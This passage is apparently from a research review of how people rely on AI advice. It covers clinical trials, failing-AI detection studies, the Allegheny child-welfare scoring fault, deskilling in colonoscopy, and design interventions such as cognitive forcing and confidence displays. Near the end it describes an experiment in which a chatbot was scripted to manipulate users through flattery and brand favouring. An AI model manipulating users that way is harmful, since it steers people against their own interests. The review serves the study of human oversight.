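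Of these, the preference for human judgement has the weakest support. In the Dutch experiments described earlier, people were about as likely to follow an algorithm as a human expert, and some of the Greek teachers deferred slightly more to the AI. Underestimating the AI fits the evidence better, since it is much the same as automation neglect.

### Two trials with real patients

Most of these experiments used old cases or test questions, so they can't show whether patients end up better off. Two large randomised trials in ordinary care provide more direct evidence. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a language model in 16 clinics that Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues,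 2026) reports the rate of interval cancers, the main outcome of MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. Interval cancers are those that screening doesn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one.

| | Penda | MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own | Radiologists |
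| What the AI did | Checked the officer's notes during the visit and gave advice | Decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and helped them detect cancers |
| Comparison | Clinical officers without the AI | Two radiologists without the AI |
| Participants | 9,691 patients | 105,934 women |
| Main outcome | Treatment failure within 14 days | Interval cancers |
| Result with AI | 2.2% | 1.55 per 1,000 |
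| Result without AI | 2.0% | 1.76 per 1,000 |

Neither trial had a group in which the AI decided alone, so the trials can show that AI improved on existing care, but not that a person and an AI together did better than the AI alone.

At Penda, treatment failure was slightly more common in the AI group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group. The reversal may be because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other. The adjusted result was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

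Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and more often judged the clinical officers' diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate when the officers had used the AI, with odds about 70% higher for each. But the experts rated what was in the records, and the AI also made the notes more complete, so some of the improvement may be in the documentation rather than the decisions.

Even if decisions improved, the improvement might not have shown up in the main outcome. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that get better without much treatment. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

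The officers also left much of the advice unused. The AI gave a red alert when it judged that something in the notes was wrong or could harm the patient. Reviewers rated the advice in 92% of 1,000 such alerts as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers considered the officers' response unjustified in 72% of cases. Some officers may have had good but unrecorded reasons, but this looks much more like under-reliance than automation bias.

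One case from Penda shows why a comparison with the AI alone can be meaningless. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed Njeri, a clinical officer who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's heart. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would have missed it on any other day, and credited the AI, GPT-4o, with helping her. GPT-4o had only her notes and could not have listened to the child's chest. The 2024 meta-analysis left out tasks like this because it required a score for the AI alone.

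In MASAI, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The trial aimed to show that interval cancers were at most 20% more common with the AI. The plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial met this aim but did not show that the AI reduced interval cancers.

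Sensitivity was 80.5% with the AI and 73.8% without it, and false alarms were equally rare. Sánchez adds that the radiologists did 44% less reading with the AI and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. About two-thirds of the rise in sensitivity comes from detecting these additional cancers, and the rest from a slightly lower rate of interval cancers. If some of the additional cancers would never have caused symptoms, the sensitivity figures overstate the benefit. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

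In the mammography experiments described earlier, wrong or missing AI prompts made readers much less accurate. Those experiments contained far more AI errors than normal screening does, so they don't necessarily conflict with these results. Radiologists in MASAI may also have missed some cancers because the software gave a low score, but the net effect Gommers and colleagues measured was favourable.

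MASAI used the AI to divide the work as well as to advise, by concentrating the second reader's time on the riskiest mammograms. The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from this division of work, which also has a drawback. In Norwegian screening data, the version of the software that MASAI used gave the top score to only 87% of the cancers that screening had found, so MASAI's rule would have sent the other 13% to a single reader.

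### Is complementarity the right goal?

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that researchers should stop treating complementarity as the gold standard. In its usual form, the test is simply whether

error of the pair < the smaller of (error of the person, error of the AI)

A pair can pass this test and still decide badly. If the person is right 50% of the time, the AI 52% and the pair 55%, the pair has achieved complementarity but is still wrong 45% of the time. The pair can also pass on average while doing worse for one group of patients. A tiny gain counts as much as a large one, even if the tiny gain takes twice as long to achieve. Ferrario and colleagues add that nobody has a good theory of how the person and the AI combine their information to produce these gains.

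They also object that researchers can calculate complementarity only once they know the right answers. A doctor can't use it to decide whether to follow the AI for today's patient, and it may disappear when the developer updates the model. These limitations are real, but they apply to almost any measure of accuracy, including the sensitivity figures that hospitals use when they buy software.

The objection about cost is more persuasive, and cost can also count in favour of a human–AI pair. Even if a trial like MASAI had found the same accuracy with and without the AI, a screening programme would have good reason to adopt the AI, because it nearly halves the reading work and radiologists have plenty of other scans to read.

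Ferrario and colleagues propose keeping complementarity, but treating a record of it as one piece of evidence that a pair is reliable for a particular task. Other evidence would include whether the pair's performance is stable when the model changes. They want to help patients, managers and regulators decide when they can reasonably accept the pair's output.

A human–AI pair may also be worth having when it is less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues point out in the 2024 meta-analysis that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation, in which case the relevant test is augmentation, or whether the pair does better than the person alone. They add that people may prevent rare but extremely harmful errors, which would barely affect an average accuracy score. Ferrario and colleagues mention accountability and patients' trust, which accuracy doesn't measure.

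These are good reasons, but some of them depend on facts that a deployer can check. If a hospital keeps radiologists in the process to catch rare and serious errors, it needs to measure how many of those errors they catch. Research on automation bias gives reason to doubt that they catch enough, because people tend to check less carefully when the AI has a good record. Keeping a person for accountability doesn't depend on accuracy in the same way, but the hospital can still measure how much accuracy it loses by doing so. In the hotel review experiment, having a person decide led to four more errors in every 100 cases.

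## Can users notice that an AI system has begun to fail?

People can be good at rejecting individual wrong outputs but poor at noticing that a system has become unreliable. A radiologist can reject a false flag by looking at the scan. To notice that the software makes twice as many errors as it did last year, the radiologist would have to compare its error rates over many scans from both periods. A hospital that expects its staff to report a failing system depends on them noticing this kind of change.

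### Why one user sees too little

A single user comes across few errors. At the Stockholm hospital, each on-call radiologist read an average of about 80 head scans in five months, of which three or four showed a bleed. If they had been using the best of the three products, which missed about one bleed in ten, each radiologist would have read a scan with a bleed that the software had missed about once every 14 months, or once every seven months if a fault had doubled the misses. They would have noticed only the misses they caught themselves, and the Stockholm radiologists caught ten out of 17.

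Feedback can also come too late to be useful. The University of Pennsylvania Health System uses an algorithm that predicts cancer patients' risk of death, so that doctors remember to discuss end-of-life wishes. According to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*, a routine technical check found that the algorithm had deteriorated. A doctor would have had to wait months to learn whether each prediction came true, and even then a single outcome proves little, since some patients with a 10% risk of dying do die.

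Without feedback, a user can only watch how often the AI disagrees with them, and their own errors blur that signal. Let p be the AI's accuracy and h the person's accuracy without it. In a yes-or-no task where their errors are unrelated, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

share of disagreements = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)h

Suppose a user is right in 75% of cases. The user will disagree with a 90% accurate AI 30% of the time, and 45% of the time if the AI's accuracy drops to 60%. The AI now makes four times as many errors, but the user sees four or five disagreements in ten cases instead of three. Five or more disagreements in ten would occur by chance about 15% of the time even if the AI were working properly.

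Users check a system less carefully when it has a good record, so they are likely to be least watchful when a reliable system starts to fail. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) warn in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* against relying too heavily on clinicians' watchfulness to keep AI safe.

### An experiment with a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice a rapid decline in an AI's accuracy. They asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and showed them an AI's answer for each recording. The paper calls all the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Participants knew that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but not that the researchers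 had edited its answers to make it fail in steps. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half had to classify the recording first and could then revise their answer, a form of cognitive forcing. The researchers expected this group to catch more of the AI's errors. The group's first answers also showed how well they did without help.

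| Recordings | AI's accuracy | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 81.5% |
| 11–20 | 60% | Above the AI's, below unaided accuracy |
| 21–30 | 50% | Above the AI's, below unaided accuracy |
| 31–40 | 0% | 58.3% |

Participants corrected some of the AI's errors, since they did better than the AI once it had begun to fail. But the judge-first group's unaided accuracy stayed about the same throughout, so participants were less accurate with a failing AI than with no AI. In the last block every recommendation was wrong, which means participants accepted about 42% of them.

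Few participants noticed that the AI had become less reliable. Afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned it without prompting. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed reduced reliability. Even this figure may be too high, because being asked could have suggested to participants that something had changed.

Judging first did not help overall. In the last block, the group that judged first got 52.1% right, compared with 64.6% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Since their unaided accuracy had held up, those who judged first must have given up many correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. The difference between the groups is less certain. Their results diverged over the four blocks by a statistically significant amount, but based on the reported averages and spreads, a gap this large in the last block alone could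 arise by chance about 9% of the time.

The participants seem to have doubted both the AI and themselves. Between the first and last blocks, average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, and confidence in their final answers fell from 3.39 to 3.04. In the judge-first group, confidence in the unaided answers also fell, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to blame disagreements on their own judgement. That would have been reasonable given what they knew, because when a 96% accurate AI and a 75% accurate person disagree, the AI is far more likely to be right, and nobody had told the participants that the 96% figure no longer applied.

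The experiment has limits. Participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information. The AI got worse within a single session and always in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction, so they can't tell how much the mismatch contributed to that block's result. A real fault would probably be less extreme. It might also be harder to notice, because it could affect only some patients or come and go, and doctors would be busier than the participants were.

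### Call workers who overrode wrong scores

A real fault at a child welfare hotline had a more encouraging result. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the family's administrative records. The county later discovered that a fault had made some of the records come back as zero. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were badly wrong.

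In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation when that score was too low, and around 30% of the others. Among families whose corrected score called for a "mandatory" investigation, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they had seen, even when that score was more than 12 points too low.

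Workers also resisted scores that were too high, but less clearly. A worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation that the tool had labelled mandatory. Workers investigated 66% of all calls with that label and 57% of those that had it by mistake. At lower scores, they investigated calls with overestimated scores about as often as correctly scored ones.

These results compare decisions with the tool's corrected score, which is only a prediction. The outcomes of the investigations give the results some independent support. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others. The workers had apparently picked out families who needed help.

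The workers do not seem to have noticed the fault, however. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that workers might have detected it if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, which implies that they did not. The workers may not have thought of their decisions as corrections. They heard a worrying call, saw a worrying history, and sent the case for investigation despite the low score. This protected the family, but the county did not learn from it that its tool was broken.

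### What the call workers had that the physicians lacked

The most important difference was probably that the call workers had other information to check the tool against. They heard the call, which the tool did not use, and could open the original records, which still had the correct data. The physicians had little beyond the heart sound, pictures of it, and the patient's age group and sex, so they had nothing else to help them settle a disagreement with the AI about the same recording.

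The score was also only one of several things call workers considered, and they were allowed to depart from it. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the workers had time to inspect the records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Because the fault affected everyone at once, the researchers couldn't test which of these advantages mattered.

Duke Health's *Comment* on the oversight of medical AI lists four conditions for a clinician's judgement to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment had most of these. They could replay a recording as often as they liked and were free to reject the AI's answer, but their knowledge of the system was out of date. The contrast with the call workers suggests that users also need access to evidence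 unaffected by the fault.

The two studies also measured different things. The county's data show what many workers did on average over thousands of calls with a mostly accurate tool, while the experiment followed individuals as an AI failed completely. The results don't show that child welfare workers are better overseers than doctors, because a doctor who can examine the patient might do much better than the participants did, and a call worker who saw only the score might do much worse.

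### Does using AI weaken unaided skill?

De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the question of whether workers who started after the tool's introduction would have handled the faulty scores as well, and it remains open. The question matters because users need their own skill to judge the AI. In the example above, where the person was right 75% of the time, a drop in the AI's accuracy from 90% to 60% raised the disagreement rate by 15 percentage points. If the person's unaided accuracy had declined to 60%, the same drop would raise the rate by only six points, from 42% to 48%.

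The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths in the bowel during the examination. The centres were in a trial, so they used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

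The 19 experienced endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). After they began using it, they found one in 22.4% of patients (145 of 648) on days without AI. The drop was six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy was almost unchanged.

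Because the researchers did not randomly assign endoscopists to use AI, other changes could explain the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier endoscopists may have been more tired, and the new patients may have differed in ways that weren't recorded. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest drops, as one would expect if those high rates had been partly due to luck.

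The results with AI are also hard to interpret. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when the AI was on, compared with 28.4% before anyone used it, although that difference could be due to chance. A busier schedule or a change in patients could have reduced detection both with and without the AI. Deskilling could also have done this, if the AI made up for only part of the loss.

I would expect a real loss of skill to take longer than three months.

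Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, raises the same doubt in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits. Lack of practice is also an unlikely cause, because the doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular use of AI made the doctors less motivated and focused when it was off. If so, the problem is more a loss of vigilance than of skill, though either would harm patients.

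### Later evidence on deskilling

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The study measured the share of patients in whom they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
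|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. But the plausible range for the experienced endoscopists includes a drop of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish drop. The AI hadn't improved their detection, so they may have had little reason to rely on it. Some of the inexperienced endoscopists did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

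Pedersen and colleagues point out that they measured performance after the AI was gone, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days. They suggest that deskilling may disappear once people stop using AI. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), makes this explanation less convincing. It followed a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, even though the centre used AI throughout. Endoscopists with high detection rates at the start continued to improve without AI, and the others stayed about the same.

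The Japanese study isn't decisive, because three years of ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill caused by AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results reassuring but notes that they come from one centre and that the team included developers of the AI. Together, the colonoscopy studies suggest that a large, lasting loss of skill is unlikely among experienced endoscopists, but they don't rule out a smaller or temporary one.

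Beginners may never develop the skill at all, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls never-skilling. The evidence here is mixed too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of six endoscopists and found better results among those who had trained with AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others, and did especially badly on questions about diagnosing errors.

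Some of the difference may come from how much of the task the technology takes over. An endoscopist with AI still has to guide the instrument and inspect the bowel, but a coding assistant can write the whole program. Lenharo also describes accountants who had used an automated system that did not involve AI for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

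### How aviation keeps manual skills alive

Airlines have dealt with this problem for decades, because pilots spend most of a flight supervising the autopilot but must be able to take over. Replying to letters about their study, the Polish researchers cite evidence that excessive automation has weakened pilots' manual skills (reply published with van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*).

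In 2013, the US aviation regulator warned airlines that manual handling errors were increasing and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. It now requires simulator training in tasks such as flying by hand at low speed and coping with unreliable airspeed readings. The airspeed exercise is particularly relevant to AI because pilots practise what to do when an instrument they normally trust is wrong.

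van de Sande and colleagues propose something similar for medicine. They want hospitals to schedule "AI-off" practice, in routine work or simulation, and to audit doctors' performance with and without AI separately. The separate audits would be useful even if fears of deskilling turn out to be exaggerated, because a hospital that measures only performance with AI won't know how its doctors would cope without it.

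The Polish endoscopists already worked without AI on many days, and their detection on those days fell. If AI caused the drop, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it, which weakens the case for AI-off practice. Practice on old cases with known answers might work better, since doctors would find out what they had missed and no patient would be at risk. But Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is no established solution to deskilling yet.

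## Which changes to the advice and the workflow help people rely on it well?

A deployer can change what the AI shows its users, when they see it, and the conditions they work under. A good change makes users accept less wrong advice without making them reject more correct advice. Making users suspicious of everything the AI produces leads them to reject more of both, but this would look like a success in an experiment that used only wrong advice.

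### Explanations

Developers add explanations so that users can see how the AI reached its answer and reject it if the reasoning is bad. The early results were disappointing. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians advice from a deliberately biased model, and image-based explanations did not fully protect them from its errors.

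People may treat an explanation as a sign of competence without reading it closely. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites a finding by Steyvers and colleagues that explanations lead users to overestimate how accurate a language model's answers are. Explanations may also be misleading. *AI in the hands of imperfect users* (Kostick-Quenet and Gerke, 2022) repeats a warning that the reasons software produces after the fact are "not necessarily the actual reasons" for its prediction, so a user could check them carefully and learn nothing about whether the prediction is right.

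Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) are more hopeful. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, they argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking easier. On this view, a coloured overlay on a scan should help more than a language model's written case for a diagnosis, which is much harder to check.

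More recent experiments suggest that a partial explanation can work better than a full one. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people saw only part of the explanation and had to work out the rest. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance in both. People can check answers in these tasks fairly easily once they look. Leaving out part of an explanation also makes right advice harder to verify, so a deployer who tries this should measure under-reliance too.

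### Showing how confident the AI is

A confidence display shows users how likely the AI's answer is to be right, so they can concentrate on the doubtful cases. For this to work, the AI must be calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right.

Suppose a calibrated AI gives 1,000 answers, with only two levels of confidence:

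| Displayed confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 800 | 784 | 16 |
| 58% | 200 | 116 | 84 |

The AI is right 90% of the time overall. A user who closely checks only the 200 low-confidence answers will review 84 of the 100 errors. If the AI had displayed 90% for every answer, it would still have been calibrated, but the display would not have helped the user find errors. A random 200 answers would have contained only about 20 of them.

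The user also has to be good at the cases where the AI has low confidence. If the user decides those 200 cases and gets 75% of them right, the final score rises from 900 to 934. If the cases are equally hard for people and the user gets only 58% right, the score stays at 900.

There is little direct evidence that confidence displays improve reliance. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested one in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions that identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestions with an explanation, and others also saw its confidence when that was low. The confidence message made no significant difference, though the experiment tested only one design.

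A display can also make confident errors harder to catch. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, people tried less hard when the AI was confident. That is sensible if the AI is well calibrated, but the 16 errors in the top row of the table will then get the least attention. If the cases change and the AI becomes overconfident, there will be more of these errors, and users will have no warning.

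Some numbers also look like probabilities when they aren't. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* (2026) warns that when software gives teachers a precise result such as "AI content: 87%", the figure may anchor their judgment before they have assessed the essay in detail. A teacher might read it as an 87% chance that the student cheated, which would be correct only if 87 of every 100 students whose essays get this score had cheated.

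### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes users think before they see or accept the advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions in the meal experiment. One group had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. Another had to answer before seeing it and could then revise. A third had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, which was meant to give them time to form their own idea.

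When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, participants followed it 48% of the time with forcing and 64% without. They chose the right ingredient 27% of the time with forcing and 8% without. People without AI got the same questions right 49% of the time, so forcing recovered slightly less than half of the lost accuracy. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly.

However, participants chose the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57% of all questions) as without it (56%). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. These losses nearly offset the gains on questions where the AI was wrong. People became more suspicious of right advice too, though less so than of wrong advice.

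Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, found a better trade-off. The experiment had 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university, with 218 in the main analysis. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, each from four options. An answer counted as right only if both choices matched an expert panel's. One group answered before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then revise, another saw the recommendation from the start, and a third had no AI. The two groups with AI each saw six right and six misleading recommendations.

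| | Right answers when the advice was wrong | Right answers when the advice was right |
|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, no forcing | 8% | About 72% |
| Buçinca and colleagues, forcing | 27% | About 67% |
| Yan, advice first | 37.3% | 66.2% |
| Yan, own answer first | 53.5% | 65.2% |

When the AI's advice was misleading, the trainee teachers who answered before seeing it did about as well as those without an AI, while those who saw it first did worse. When the advice was correct, answering first made no significant difference, but the plausible range includes a loss of about 12 percentage points. Yan did not design the study to prove that answering first is harmless, and the results don't show that it is.

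Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. On Yan's figures, answering first raises accuracy by 16.2 points when the advice is wrong and lowers it by 1.0 point when the advice is right, so it improves overall accuracy if the AI is wrong in more than about 6% of cases. On Buçinca and colleagues' figures, the threshold is about 21%. A hospital whose AI errs in 2% of cases might therefore lose accuracy by making users answer first every time. It would make more sense to require a first answer only where errors are likely, as with the low-confidence answers in the confidence example above, 42% of which were wrong.

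Answering before seeing the advice made the trainee teachers only slightly less confident when they were wrong. When misleading advice was on offer, they were on average 63% confident in wrong final answers, compared with 65% in the group that saw the advice first. Their average overconfidence was much lower (17 percentage points instead of 32), but mainly because they were right more often.

A first answer can also make people stubborn, as it may have done with the dermatologists described earlier. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists were more willing to accept an AI's recommendation when it agreed with their own judgment.

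### What forcing costs, and where it has failed

Extra steps take time and can annoy users. In the meal experiment, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the others (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also reported slightly less trust in them and less desire to use them, but these differences could be due to chance. In the Stockholm study, a 30-second wait for every scan would have added about 33 hours over five months, although radiologists could have used that time to read the images. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (2025) quotes the view that professionals in high-stakes work may tolerate such steps, while consumers usually abandon systems that demand effort.

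Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mostly benefited people who enjoy mental effort. This was true for the full task, which included picking the best replacement. But when identifying the ingredient to remove, other people gained almost as much (17 points, compared with 21).

Forcing steps don't always reduce over-reliance. Answering first did not help in the heart-sound experiment, possibly because participants had little except the recording to check the AI against, whereas the trainee teachers could go back to the evidence in the scenario. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing steps with 373 people making decisions about mental health emergencies, and none reduced the influence of a biased AI.

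In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions about the plans that AI systems now often present before doing a task. They had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

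According to the paper's abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. However, the group that answered them relied on wrong output significantly less than the what-if group did, but not significantly less than the group with no questions. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of judging the output correctly were 55% lower with the assumption questions than with none. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, although these had the worst raw results. A deployer therefore can't choose between forcing steps by asking users which they prefer.

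A well-timed warning may help people without requiring any effort from them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that the researchers had scripted to manipulate them, for example through flattery or by favouring a brand. People without protection followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for people who saw warnings at the moment of manipulation. A group that also had to write a reply to each warning did not differ significantly from the group without protection.

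With only 30 people per group, the experiment can't establish that the written reply made the warnings less effective. It measured only whether people followed manipulative recommendations, so it can't show whether the warnings would also make them less likely to follow good advice. Such warnings need a second system that can recognise bad advice, and the one in this experiment matched the script about 80% of the time.

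### Asking questions or arguing both sides

An AI can also provide information without recommending anything. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical or police help to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI gave only a descriptive flag, their decisions remained unbiased.

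This result is encouraging, but the flags may have protected people only by influencing them less. If so, accurate flags would also correct fewer of people's mistakes, and using flags would reduce over-reliance only by increasing under-reliance. To check this, a deployer would need to compare flags with recommendations on cases people tend to get wrong without the AI.

The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) compared an AI that gave advice with one that only asked reflective questions. The study gave 3,793 British and American adults problems that usually lead to biased choices. In one, many people kept an inferior meeting room because they had already paid for it. Among people without an AI, the share who kept the room was 29 percentage points higher when they had paid a large sum than when they had paid a small one. Advice cut this difference to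 16 points, but reflective questions did not reduce it significantly. Advice also did better than reflective questions on a problem about judging a decision by its outcome.

Advice wasn't always better. In a problem about magazine subscriptions, the AI gave incoherent advice, and people who received it were more easily swayed by a misleading third option. The reflective AI made people's answers to two related moral dilemmas more consistent, at least in one order. People also dropped out more often when they had an AI. Among those who started, 94% of the group without an AI finished, compared with 70% of the group with the advising AI and 65% of the group with the reflective one. The people who stayed may have been unusually patient, so the differences between groups are uncertain.

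An agent could also present the best case for each option. The farm trial gives a good reason to try this, since participants mostly took whichever side the agent argued for. An agent could explain the case for measuring yield per hectare and the case for measuring it per unit of cost, then show how much the advisory service had helped on each measure. However, the farm trial did not test this approach, and an agent could still favour one side through the order or quality of its arguments.

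Having the AI argue both sides suits decisions where both options are defensible, but it could do harm where one answer is probably right. If an AI assigns a 95% probability to a bleed on a scan, equally persuasive arguments for and against would hide that probability from the radiologist. People would reject more of the AI's wrong advice, but also more of its right advice. The AI could avoid this by giving its probability alongside the two arguments.

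### Training

Training alone has a weak record. The doctors in Pakistan followed planted errors despite their 20-hour course. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research suggesting that steps taken at the moment of decision improve diagnosis more than lessons about bias do. In *AI Watchdog*, participants who were briefed on manipulative tactics beforehand had the highest rates of spotting manipulation. However, they did not follow the chatbot's steering significantly less often than people without a briefing, so recognising bad advice may not be enough to resist it.

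Good advice also doesn't seem to teach people to avoid the same mistake on their own. After the main part of its experiment, BIT removed the AI and gave everyone similar problems. People who had used the AI did no better on them than people who had never had it.

Practice with wrong advice is more promising because trainees can learn which errors they miss. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice. It also recommends that clinicians make their own assessment first and pause when the AI's output conflicts with the patient's condition.

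How well such practice works probably depends on how often the advice in it is wrong. If half the advice in training is wrong, trainees may learn to distrust the AI in general and then reject correct advice at work, where the AI might be wrong in only 2% of cases. Instructors can reduce this risk by including plenty of correct advice and giving feedback after each case. They should also score separately how often trainees accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

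### Time, incentives and monotony

Even a well-trained user needs enough time to check the AI's work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people with grading experience 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had marked 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most started by regrading each answer and comparing their mark with the AI's, but concluded that they could not check them all this way. Many found the work frustrating, and some felt useless.

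Participants then looked for a smaller set of answers to check. Some chose answers with zero or full marks, where they expected more errors, or looked for students whom the AI might have failed unfairly. Others picked answers that were easy or fun to check, which is unlikely to catch the worst mistakes. Several groups wanted to see the AI's confidence, and one participant would have started with the answers where it was lowest. A confidence display is useful for this when nobody has time to check everything.

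The participants also designed their own interfaces. Two groups left out the button to accept or reject each mark, because it would encourage people to regrade everything. That makes sense, but the deployer then needs another way to record which answers someone has checked. Otherwise, an answer nobody opened will look the same as one an overseer approved.

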